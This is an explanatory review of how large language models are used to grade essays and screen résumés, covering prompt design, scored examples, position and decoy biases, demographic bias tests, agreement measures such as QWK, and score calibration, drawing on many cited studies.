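# Large language models as graders and résumé screeners: how their biases are found and how far they can be reduced

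## What graders and résumé screeners built on language models do

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Trained on a vast body of writing, it can reply to almost anything a person types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Teachers, testing bodies and employers now use these models to mark essays and sort job applications, though developers did not build them specifically for either task. Usually, someone writes instructions, pastes in a student's answer or an applicant's résumé, and asks for a score, a ranking or a summary.

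People used automated graders and résumé screeners, and worried about their fairness, before large language models existed. Setting up an essay grader used to take specialists and thousands of marked essays, but now a paragraph of instructions is enough. The people who write those instructions can rarely look inside the model, so they have to learn about its mistakes by giving it documents and studying the scores.

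### From a prompt to a score

A prompt is the text a person gives to a model. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, describes the core operation as predicting the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The model's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training sets.

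Suppose a teacher gives a model an essay, a rubric describing what earns each score, and a request for a score from 1 to 6. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If "4" is by far the most probable, the essay gets a 4. The model has no separate scoring mechanism and generates the score as text, just as it generates any justification. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which changes the text that precedes the score but not how the model generates the score. Most services also pick with some randomness among the probable tokens, so the same essay can get a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next.

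In zero-shot scoring, the prompt gives the model instructions but no scored examples. A teacher might write, "Score this answer from 0 to 2. Give one point for naming evaporation and one for saying that heat causes it," and then add the student's answer. In few-shot scoring, the teacher also includes a few answers that already have marks, perhaps one for each possible score, before the new answer. An employer can do the same with a job description and two or three old applications, each with a recruiter's verdict. The examples don't change the model's weights. They affect the reply only as part of the prompt, so the operator has to include them each time.

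*Towards Smarter Hiring* (Maity, Deroy and Sarkar, 2025) used a zero-shot prompt to have language models score 3,890 transcripts of mock job interviews with students who spoke English as a second language. The prompt gives the model the role of a mentor, includes the interview question and the student's reply, and defines fluency, coherence, tone, relevance, conciseness and grammaticality in one sentence each. For each criterion, the model must give a rating from 0 to 5, list the faults and suggest improvements. The models received no audio, so they rated "fluency" from software-generated transcripts of about 70 words.

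Three professional HR managers reviewed the same transcripts with similar instructions. The two strongest models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave scores close to the managers' but often missed errors and offered vague advice. Those models date from 2023, so the result is of historical interest only, but the structure of the prompt is still typical.

### Scorers trained for one job

The older way to build a scorer starts from examples. Maity and colleagues recount that early systems for scoring speech relied on features engineers chose by hand. Later systems retrain a language model, which means changing its weights with further examples.

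In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024), of the testing company Cambium Assessment, trained a language model called XLNet to score essays. They used a public collection of 25,488 persuasive essays by students in grades 6 to 12, each scored by human raters. They trained the model on about 12,400 of these essays and used another 3,100 to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The model's final layer output a single number instead of text, and training adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between that number and the human score. On the remaining 10,356 essays, which were not used in training, the model agreed with the human scores more closely than two human raters typically agreed with each other.

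A résumé screener of this type learns from past hiring records instead of marked essays, so it will reproduce past recruiters' preferences, whether they came from good judgement or prejudice.

A model trained specifically for scoring is narrow and expensive, but training it requires human-scored work, which can also be used to test it. A teacher with a chatbot and a rubric has no such collection of scored work, and the model will still return a confident-looking score. The teacher can't count on the developer for evidence that the score is accurate, either. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether AI companies offer any validity guarantees for hiring that outsiders could verify, and they urge employers to run their own evaluations.

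An operator is a school, testing body or employer that uses a model it did not build. Before the model runs, the operator chooses the wording of the instructions, the rubric, the examples, and how much of the essay or application to include. Afterwards, it decides what to do with the reply. A school, for example, can average several scores, convert them to another scale, pass doubtful cases to a teacher or discard the result. The operator of a commercial model cannot see or change what happens in between. Some developers publish their models' weights, and an operator with technical staff can run and alter those models.

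### The jobs and who uses models for them

In education, these graders score work ranging from full essays to short answers of a sentence or two, where the rubric may be only a list of points to look for. They score transcripts of spoken answers the same way. Many also write comments.

Language models do a wider range of tasks in hiring than in grading. A model can extract degrees, dates and skills from a résumé into a form, compare the result with a job description, choose between two applicants or rank all of them. It can also summarise an application for a recruiter or answer questions such as which applicants have managed a budget. Summaries and answers are harder to audit than scores because they give no number to compare across applicants. A summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job may hurt them as much as a low score.

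Many teachers use AI, but few use it to grade. The polling company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 545 US teachers in April and May 2026 for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). It found that 62% had used AI in their work, and 15% of those users, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. OECD data from 2024 show a similar level internationally. About a third of teachers used AI for work, and a quarter of those, or roughly one teacher in twelve, used it to assess or mark.

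Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reports a higher figure, with 16% of US public school teachers using AI to grade at least once a month. Gallup asked about each task separately and counted adaptive learning systems as well as chatbots as AI, which may explain some of the gap. Teachers' overall use of AI has barely changed since. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) puts use among K-12 educators at 59% for the last year, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reports little change over the year.

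Vendors' surveys show higher rates of general AI use. TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, polled 11,500 educators worldwide, and 80% said they had used generative AI in their classrooms, but only 4% named grading as a use, according to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026). Most teachers who do grade with AI probably work out the method for themselves. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that 18% of the 2,069 US teachers Gallup surveyed in early 2026 had received any formal guidance from administrators on using AI. None of these surveys covers testing companies, which score far more essays than any one teacher.

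The most detailed figures on hiring come from SHRM, an American association of human-resources staff, which surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In the survey, 39% said their organisation used AI in its HR function, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Large employers receive more applications, so the share of applicants who encounter such a tool is probably higher than the share of employers who use one. An April 2026 SHRM article lists screening and matching résumés among the most common recruiting uses, along with writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews. Over half of the respondents said their organisation did not formally measure whether its AI investments succeeded. SHRM has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI training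 to HR staff, though its figures are well below those more widely quoted.

Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, polled 1,000 hiring managers, and 79% said their company used AI "somewhere in hiring or recruiting". Bramwell (2026), in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, reports that this use was mostly administrative or early-stage, so the 79% would include companies that use AI only to schedule interviews. Castleman and colleagues repeat a claim, which they qualify with "allegedly", that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter and rank candidates.

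These figures all cover "AI", which includes older software. Nobody knows how many employers simply give résumés to a general-purpose model. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies do, and cite anecdotal evidence of individual recruiters doing it without their employer's approval, but they note that reliable statistics are unavailable because of business secrecy.

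### Five things called bias

A valid scorer responds only to the quality it is supposed to measure. Castleman and colleagues apply this idea to hiring with two rules, which depend on dividing everything in a résumé into attributes that matter for the job and attributes that do not. If one applicant has every relevant qualification that another has, plus at least one more, a valid screener must rank the first applicant higher. If both have the same relevant qualifications, it must favor neither, whatever their names or hobbies. Neither rule covers most real pairs of applicants, because each applicant has some relevant qualification the other lacks, so following both rules is a minimum requirement.

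A scorer can fall short of validity in several ways, and people use the word "bias" for at least five of them:

- Scores that are wrong for everyone. A grader gives nearly every essay a 3 out of 6, whoever wrote it.
- Different scores for the same text under a different name. A résumé gets 8 out of 10 as Todd Becker's and 7 as Darnell Washington's.
- Larger errors for one group's real work. A grader matches human raters on essays by native speakers but marks second-language writers half a point too low.
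- Unequal selection rates. A screener shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women.
- Reactions to irrelevant features. A résumé ranks higher in one column than in two.

Bias triggered by a name and bias related to how people write need different tests, and a scorer can pass one while failing the other. A name-swap test changes only the name on a document and scores it again. This isolates the effect of the name but cannot detect errors that depend on the writing itself. Detecting those requires a subgroup comparison, which compares a model's errors on real work by different groups. Kwako and Ormerod compared students whose essays had received the same human score. Their trained model still scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations below White students, and girls 0.06 above boys. These gaps are small, but large enough to matter to a student near a pass mark. They are measured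 against human raters, who may be biased themselves, so a gap could in principle mean that the model was correcting a human prejudice.

Selection rates are even harder to interpret. If more of the men in a particular pool have the required licence, a valid screener will shortlist more men. The unequal rate is a reason to look further and may itself have legal consequences, but it does not establish that the model made a mistake. Castleman and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing pairs of equally qualified résumés, so a screener that has to choose between them should pick each group about half the time.

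Layout and style can contribute to the other problems. An identity cue is anything in a text that suggests a person's race, gender, first language or other group, such as a name. A hobby, a college or a spoken language can be a proxy, which is an identity cue that does not state the identity. If a model marks down phrasing that one group uses more often, that group's scores fall even when no names appear.

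Some of this bias probably comes from the training text, because a model that learns to predict human writing also picks up the associations in it. Delikoura and colleagues cite research showing that language models link names and dialects with particular traits and occupations, and that models have given more confident or positive assessments in response to prompts with men's names than to the same prompts with women's names.

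Developers then train their models further to follow instructions and avoid offensive or discriminatory replies, which can shift the models' biases in another direction. Castleman and colleagues found that for some occupations, including software engineering, certain models chose Black and female applicants more often than equally qualified White and male ones. They interpret this as "over-alignment", meaning that training against discrimination overcorrected. That is plausible, but their experiment measured only the models' choices, not the training that led to them. An operator also sees only the choices, and the prompt may contribute to them too, for instance through few-shot examples that reflect one recruiter's preferences.

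## Setting up the task: prompts, examples and score formats

The instructions, examples and answer format an operator chooses can matter as much as the model, and some of these choices introduce biases unrelated to names or dialects.

### Rubric wording

Human raters who share a rubric usually train together and discuss the hard cases. A model gets only the prompt, so if the rubric gives points for "good style" without defining it, the model's training largely determines what counts as good style.

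Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring*, tested how much the wording matters, using small models that are now well out of date. They had ChatGPT turn the official marking guides for a set of school essays into four traits, such as organisation, with a description of what earns each score. Agreement with human raters fell a lot when they removed the descriptions. When ChatGPT wrote the criteria without seeing the official guides, the results were almost the same on average but varied more from one essay question to the next.

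Longer rubrics don't reliably help. In a review of earlier work on essay scoring, *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yoshida, which found that more detailed rubrics often don't improve agreement. Each extra criterion can also reward the wrong thing. If a science rubric includes "natural phrasing", second-language writers will lose points for something the teacher didn't intend to test.

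### Scored examples

Examples show a model how a particular group of raters uses the scale, which is hard to put into words. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) measured the effect on 541 essays by American third and fourth graders. The basic prompt contained the task, the rubric and a request to reason step by step. A fuller prompt also told the model to act as a rater who knows how children of that age write, and included five scored essays.

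Agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), rose from 0.46 to 0.72 for GPT-4o, from 0.43 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.30 to 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 4. Each gain was larger than the 0.16 gap between the best and worst models with the basic prompt, so the prompt made more difference than the model. PEG, an older type of scoring program trained on many essays from the same grades, did slightly better at 0.76.

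In their mock-interview study, by contrast, Maity and colleagues put two, four and then eight scored answers into the prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and found no substantial improvement over zero-shot scoring, though there was plenty of room for it. GPT-4 Turbo's average scores were close to the HR managers', but the model often disagreed with them about which students were better. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.21 for fluency and 0.44 for tone, the highest of the six. A tau of 0.21 means that the model and the managers put roughly 60% of pairs of students in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

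The interview study used older models, which may fully explain the difference. Another possibility is that examples can convey a standard only if the raters share one. Huang and Wilson's raters were professionals with extensive training, and they agreed almost perfectly (0.91) on a small sample of 57 essays, while the three HR managers agreed only moderately with one another.

A model may copy any pattern in the examples, including ones the operator never noticed. If four of the five example essays got a 3, the model may treat 3 as the usual answer. If the only rejected application in the prompt came from a career changer, the model may score the next career changer lower. The order of the examples could matter too, because the last one sits closest to the new text. An operator can easily check whether order matters by shuffling the examples and scoring the same twenty or so texts again.

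### One overall score or separate traits

Asking for one overall score leaves the weighting to the model. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, revealed these weights by deleting evidence from résumés. For each of 14 jobs in India, they started with an AI-written résumé that met every requirement, then made versions that lacked up to three required qualifications or had up to three extra preferred ones. They ran the 210 résumés through four open-weight models, 20 times each.

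The job description for a backend software engineer listed both databases and automated testing as required. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by about 20 points out of 100 when the database evidence was removed, and by about 4 when the testing evidence was removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell by about 4 without the database evidence and rose by 2 without the testing evidence. An employer who asks about each qualification separately can set the weights and see when a model misses something.

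Scoring traits separately may also improve agreement with human raters. Lee and colleagues held a separate conversation with the model about each trait, so that a low mark for spelling would not lower the mark for ideas. They then averaged the trait scores and rescaled the averages to cover the full scoring range. On essays by people taking an English-language test, QWK rose from 0.375 to 0.587 for Mistral 7B and from 0.275 to 0.526 for ChatGPT. On the school essays, ChatGPT's QWK rose only slightly, from 0.407 to 0.430.

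Some of that gain probably comes from the stretching. But stretching also makes a student's score depend on who else handed in work, because the weakest and strongest essays in the batch set the ends of the scale. Maity and colleagues, who did no stretching, gave each of their six criteria its own prompt and saw no general improvement.

### What to ask about an application

With job applications, the operator also has to decide how much of the judgement to hand over. Four different tasks go by the name of screening:

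- **Retrieval by text similarity.** A program converts the job description and every résumé into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar numbers, and returns the closest résumés. This is fast enough for thousands of applications, but it doesn't check whether anyone meets a requirement. Someone who did the right work and describes it in unusual terms may rank low.
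- **Extracting facts.** The model only fills in a form, and a person or an ordinary program applies the employer's rule. Anyone can check the form against the résumé.
- **Summarising.** The model chooses what the recruiter sees, and the recruiter does the judging.
- **Judging.** The model gives a score, a verdict or a ranking. It reads the evidence, weighs it and applies a standard in one step, so a wrong result is hard to trace to its cause.

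Extraction is the easiest of these to check, but models can still do it badly. Roy and colleagues had four models label each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably noticed the preferred qualifications the researchers had added, but their detection rate for missing required qualifications ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3.

Many systems chain these tasks. For instance, a system might use retrieval to cut 2,000 applications to 50, then have a model judge those 50. A fairness test of the judging prompt can't detect anything that went wrong when the other 1,950 were removed.

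### Scoring alone, comparing pairs or ranking a list

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to put a number on either. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) found the same with small language models. When the models scored machine-written summaries one at a time from 1 to 10, their scores had a correlation of 0.20 or less with human ratings. When they compared summaries in pairs, most models with at least three billion parameters reached 0.30 to 0.50. ChatGPT, which was far larger, reached 0.38 to 0.45 when scoring summaries one at a time, so comparing pairs may mostly help small models.

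Comparing pairs also takes many requests. A pool of N applicants needs N × (N − 1) of them to compare every pair in both orders, which is 9,900 for 100 applicants. An operator can compare a random subset of pairs instead, but loses some accuracy.

A forced choice also magnifies small differences. If a model would rate one CV 7.1 and another 7.0, it may pick the same one every time. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found that 22 models, choosing between a CV with a woman's name and one with a man's, picked the woman's in 56.9% of pairs. When the same models rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the difference between women and men was negligible. Individual scores may be too coarse to register a slight preference, but that also keeps the preference from deciding who gets the interview.

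### Position bias

When a prompt presents two applicants, a model may favour one because of the order in which they appear. This is called position bias. Rozado's experiment covered 700 job descriptions from 70 professions. For each description, every model was twice given two AI-written CVs from the relevant profession and had to name the better candidate. The models chose the first CV in 63.5% of 30,690 usable decisions, compared with the roughly 50% expected without position bias. The preference for the first CV was statistically significant in 21 of the 22 models, and the remaining model leaned towards the second.

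Labels also have an effect, though a smaller one. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and put each first equally often, Candidate A won 52.3% of the time. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in one system for ranking lists of résumés, an apparent advantage for the résumé listed first came mainly from its label, "A".

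Newer models have position bias too, sometimes in the opposite direction. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best in last place and worse the closer it was to the top.

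Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models and found that candidates listed first had an advantage as large as any demographic effect they measured. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested three small models from 2024 and found that being listed first helped among strong résumés, while being listed later helped among weak ones. With three options, two of the models sometimes favoured the middle one.

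A general rule such as "mark the first candidate down" therefore won't work. An operator has to measure the bias for its own model, prompt and kind of applicant. The bias matters most where the order isn't random. If software sorts applicants by surname, the same people benefit every time, and because surnames differ between ethnic groups, alphabetical order could turn a position bias into an ethnic bias.

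#### Ties or distorted judgements

One explanation for position bias, which *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues for, is that the model has no preference but has to answer somehow. The paper treats a model that always picks "A", whichever option that is, as indifferent, and reports that such cases become rarer as models get larger. Models also recognise ties when they can. Vohra and Ravikiran's models declared a tie in every comparison of candidates with identical content. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time to choose between two candidates whose identical traits were listed in a different order.

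Ties can't fully explain the effect of presentation order, though. In Roy and colleagues' pairs, one résumé had more of the qualifications for the job, and human experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of their judgements. Presentation order still changed which résumé won, even though the models could answer "tie" and included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest open-weight models.

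Yin and colleagues give an example of how a tie can hide a real preference. Suppose a model values one résumé at 5.0 and another at 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Whichever résumé comes first will win, so the two look tied. The operator can then turn up the temperature, a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and ask many times. If this adds random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, the better résumé wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall, which reveals the preference. When the researchers tried this on real prompts, they found one résumé that was 1.5 times as likely to win as its rival, a case where the order can lead the model to choose a candidate it otherwise rates lower.

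#### Running both orders

The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs this way, picking the same person both times in 73 pairs and whoever comes first in the other 27. The person listed first wins 127 of the 200 decisions, or 63.5%. This matches Rozado's figure, though other combinations of results would too. After averaging, each person in the 27 unstable pairs has one win and one loss. This removes the advantage of being listed first but leaves those pairs tied, so the operator needs another way to decide them.

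Running each pair once in a random order takes half as many model calls and also removes the average advantage. However, the random order then decides the result for the 27 unstable pairs, and the operator can't tell which pairs those were. Running both orders identifies them, so a recruiter can look at those applicants.

Liusie and colleagues suggest a correction for operators who can see the model's probabilities. Normally the candidate listed first wins if the model gives it a probability above 0.5. If candidates listed first win too often, the operator raises that threshold, perhaps to 0.6, until they win half the time. This too corrects the bias only on average. Lists are harder to handle because four résumés have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so an operator can only try a sample.

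### A third candidate who should not matter

Adding a candidate nobody should hire can change which of the others wins. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this with a design from consumer research. One of their prompts asks GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to hire a nurse, and states that clinical decision-making and patient care are equally important. The candidates have these years of experience:

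| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Rival | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

The model first chooses between the target and the rival, and then among the target, the rival and the decoy. The decoy is worse than the target on both counts, so the model should never choose it. The decoy also adds no information about whether the target is better than the rival, so including it should not raise the target's chances.

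The decoy raised the target's chances for all six jobs tested with both models, except for mechanical engineers with GPT-4. The researchers averaged over all the possible orders, so position bias can't account for the result. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4, the more capable model. When the researchers made the decoy worse than the rival on both counts, the rival benefited instead. A decoy that was worse than both candidates made little difference. With GPT-3.5, the decoy also helped more when its pronoun matched the target's, although gender had no bearing on the job.

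Averaging over orders hides how unstable the individual decisions were. In one order for the nursing job, GPT-4 went from almost never choosing the target to almost always choosing it when the decoy was added.

The researchers added a long warning to the prompt that explained the decoy effect, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it. On average, neither this warning nor rewording the recruiter's role made a significant difference to the effect. Both models are now very old, and they had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so an employer can't use the experiment to estimate how large the effect is in a current model.

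Decoys can appear in real applicant pools by accident. A broad retrieval step brings in weaker versions of good candidates, and an applicant's outdated CV may still be on file next to the current one. Valkanova and Yordanov also point out that applicants could deliberately submit a second, worse CV under another name. Removing duplicates helps with the outdated CVs. Scoring each application alone removes the problem, because the decoy is never in the same prompt as the target.

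### A yes or no, a number or an average

A yes-or-no answer is easy to act on, but the operator can't see the standard the model sets for a yes. Roy and colleagues compared three ways of asking about the same résumés. The table gives the share of the 14 jobs in which a model's average judgement got worse after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé. For yes-or-no answers, "worse" means fewer shortlistings over the 20 runs.

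| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

The comparison makes the 0-to-100 scale look somewhat better than it is, because even a half-point drop counts, and random variation alone would produce a drop about half the time. The yes-or-no results are still worrying, because these résumés lacked three things the employer required, and for most jobs Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted them as often as before. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the backend engineer's résumé on every run, even though its average score for that résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5.

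A numeric score lets the operator choose the cutoff, but a cutoff that suits one model may not suit another. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own yes answers from its no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two models. An employer who switches models and keeps the old cutoff could shortlist a very different number of people.

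Recording only the model's most probable score also loses information, because two essays can share that score but have different averages when each possible score is weighted by its probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 3, 0.4 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5. The most probable score is 3, but the weighted average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6. For another essay, the model might give 0.5 to a 3, 0.4 to a 2 and 0.1 to a 1. The most probable score is again 3, but the weighted average is 2.4.

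Liusie and colleagues tried a method of this kind, called G-Eval, on their summaries. With the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the correlation with human ratings of coherence rose from 0.10 to 0.53. G-Eval also uses more detailed prompts, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the averaging.

Some services don't reveal the probabilities. An operator can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, as Valkanova and Yordanov did with GPT-4, taking 100 answers for each order of candidates. Models that write out their reasoning usually need repeated runs too. By the time such a model reaches the score, its reasoning has mostly determined the number, so nearly all the probability is on that number and the uncertainty shows up only as variation between runs.

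### Asking for reasons before the score

A model's reasons can affect its score only if it writes them before the score. Lee and colleagues had the model quote relevant passages from the essay and comment on each before scoring, to keep it from making generic remarks. Simply asking for reasons helped less. On the English-test essays, ChatGPT reached a QWK of 0.275 when asked for reasons before an overall score, compared with 0.258 when given a full human rubric and not asked for reasons. Mistral 7B also did better when asked for reasons (0.375 compared with 0.232), but the smallest model did slightly worse.

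Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better scoring. When Rangel and Davalos gave 1,000 school essays to 18 open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B wrote an average of 62 tokens per essay, and its scores agreed more closely with the human raters' than those of Kimi-K2.6, which wrote 1,862 tokens and cost about 25 times as much. Comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but the result gives schools a reason to check that longer answers improve scoring before paying for them.

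Operators who process many texts usually require a fixed output format with separate fields for the score and the reason, so that software can read the reply. Rangel and Davalos did this and got a readable score for nearly every essay, though they cite research showing that strict formats can make a model's reasoning worse. The order of the fields also matters, because if the score comes first and the model hasn't reasoned beforehand, it generates the score and then a justification for it.

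## Checking accuracy and correcting the score scale

An operator can check a prompt by running it on texts that people have already scored and comparing the two sets of scores. This is fairly easy for essays, because teachers and examiners score them all the time. Résumés are harder, because no employer has a record of the score each applicant deserved.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check is to count how often the model's score is within a point of the human score, but this can make a useless grader look good. In the sample of 1,000 school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, human raters gave 85% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. A program that gave every essay a 3 would therefore be within a point 85% of the time.

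Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) allows for this by comparing a model's errors with the errors that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays with a human score of i and a model score of j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect after randomly shuffling the model's scores among the essays. K is the number of score levels. Because the weight w squares the difference, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. The (K − 1)² cancels out, so QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the human and model scores to the average squared difference after shuffling. The program that always gives a 3 has a QWK of 0, since shuffling its scores changes nothing.

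Here are two imaginary graders with the same QWK:

| | Human score | Shifted grader | Compressed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Essay B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Essay C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Essay D | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Average squared difference | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average squared difference after shuffling | | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| QWK | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Subtracting a point from every score makes the shifted grader perfect. The same correction would make the compressed grader worse, because its average is already right. Correcting the compressed grader requires doubling each score's distance from 3. The shifted grader treats all students alike, while the compressed grader takes a point from the best writer and gives one to the weakest, which can also open gaps between groups of students whose scores lie in different parts of the scale.

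Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a close approximation that separates these problems from a more serious one:

QWK ≈ r × 2σₘσₕ / (σₘ² + σₕ² + (μₘ − μₕ)²)

Here r is the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores, σₘ and σₕ are their spreads (standard deviations), and μₘ and μₕ are their averages. The fraction is 1 when the averages and spreads match, and smaller otherwise. Both imaginary graders have a correlation of 1 and a fraction of 0.80, so simple arithmetic can correct their scores. A low correlation means that the model and the raters disagree about which essays are better, and shifting or stretching the scores can't change that.

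A common rule requires a QWK of at least 0.70 before a program scores essays alongside people. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give several reasons not to rely on QWK alone. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 1 and 3, QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead, QWK rises to nearly 0.8, although they disagree as much as before. In another example, two raters give the same score to more than 99% of 1,000 essays, but QWK is only 0.49 because almost every essay gets a 9 and chance would produce nearly the same agreement.

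Doewes and colleagues also altered the results of a real scoring program while keeping the share of exact matches at 66%. As more of the matches fell on one middle score, QWK dropped from 0.765 to 0.599, enough to turn a pass into a fail. A decent grader could therefore get a low QWK at a school whose students all write at a similar level. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) report in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that QWK is also unstable on small sets of essays. They recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, a related measure that estimates chance agreement differently. Whichever measure operators choose, they should also look at the full table of human scores against model scores, where problems like compression are easy to see.

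### How close current models come

Rangel and Davalos drew their essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of writing by American students in grades 6 to 10. They gave 18 open-weight models the official rubric but no scored examples, and none reached 0.70. GLM-5.2 came closest at 0.604, the median was 0.481, and gpt-oss-20b was lowest at 0.268.

*Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (Ormerod and Kehat, 2025) reports that human raters agree with one another at 0.745 on this collection. Ormerod and Kehat trained six models on the collection's scored essays, and the models reached 0.78 to 0.80 on essays they hadn't seen. None of the six was large by current standards, and the smallest had 110 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

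Size didn't help much without training either. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.578, not significantly different from GLM-5.2, which has 24 times as many parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, did no better than a version less than a fifth of its size. Newer versions weren't reliably better. GLM-5.3, for example, scored only 0.499.

The best commercial models did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the level at which human raters agree with one another. But Rangel and Davalos ran the commercial models on only 50 essays, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85 and overlaps with those of the best open-weight models on the same essays. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, though, and GLM-5.2 reached only 0.594 on those 50 essays. Until someone runs the commercial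 models on the full sample, it's unclear whether the problems of the open-weight models also affect the strongest commercial ones.

All 18 open-weight models compressed their scores. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for the human raters, and the spread of the median model's scores was 0.62 times that of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that the raters scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that the raters scored 1. The average score can hide this compression, as it did for Kimi-K2.6, whose average was within 0.01 points of the human average. Combining models doesn't help, because they all score too close to the middle. The median score of the three best models had a QWK of 0.594, slightly below GLM-5.2 alone.

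The models' scores were also much less closely related to essay length than human scores were. The rank correlation with word count was 0.73 for human scores and 0.42 for the median model's scores. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points too low.

Calibration seems to limit the models less than Rangel and Davalos conclude. They describe the models as close to human graders in how they order essays but off in scale. If a model has the right average and 0.62 times the human spread, the fraction in Uto's formula is 2 × 0.62 / (1 + 0.62²), or about 0.90. Compression of that size would lower an otherwise perfect grader's QWK only to 0.90, but the median model's QWK is 0.481. Most of the gap must come from disagreement about which essays are better, and much of that disagreement concerns length.

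### Calibrating with a few dozen essays

Calibration uses a small set of human-scored texts to map a model's scores onto the human scale. It doesn't change the model, so it also works with commercial models. One method matches percentiles. If an essay's model score is higher than 90% of model scores, the essay gets the human score that is higher than 90% of human scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a version that first combines a model's scores for separate traits into a finer-grained overall score.

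The finer score matters because calibration can't separate essays that the model scored the same. If a model gives 400 essays a 3, calibration can change all of them to 4s or none of them. Rangel and Davalos ran into this problem when they calibrated the best model's whole-number scores with 100 human-scored essays. QWK fell from 0.575 to 0.538, and the share of essays that were two or more points off rose from about 7% to 20%, because stretching the scale also made the model's errors larger. (The 0.575 is lower than GLM-5.2's 0.604 because they chose the best model separately from each small calibration set.)

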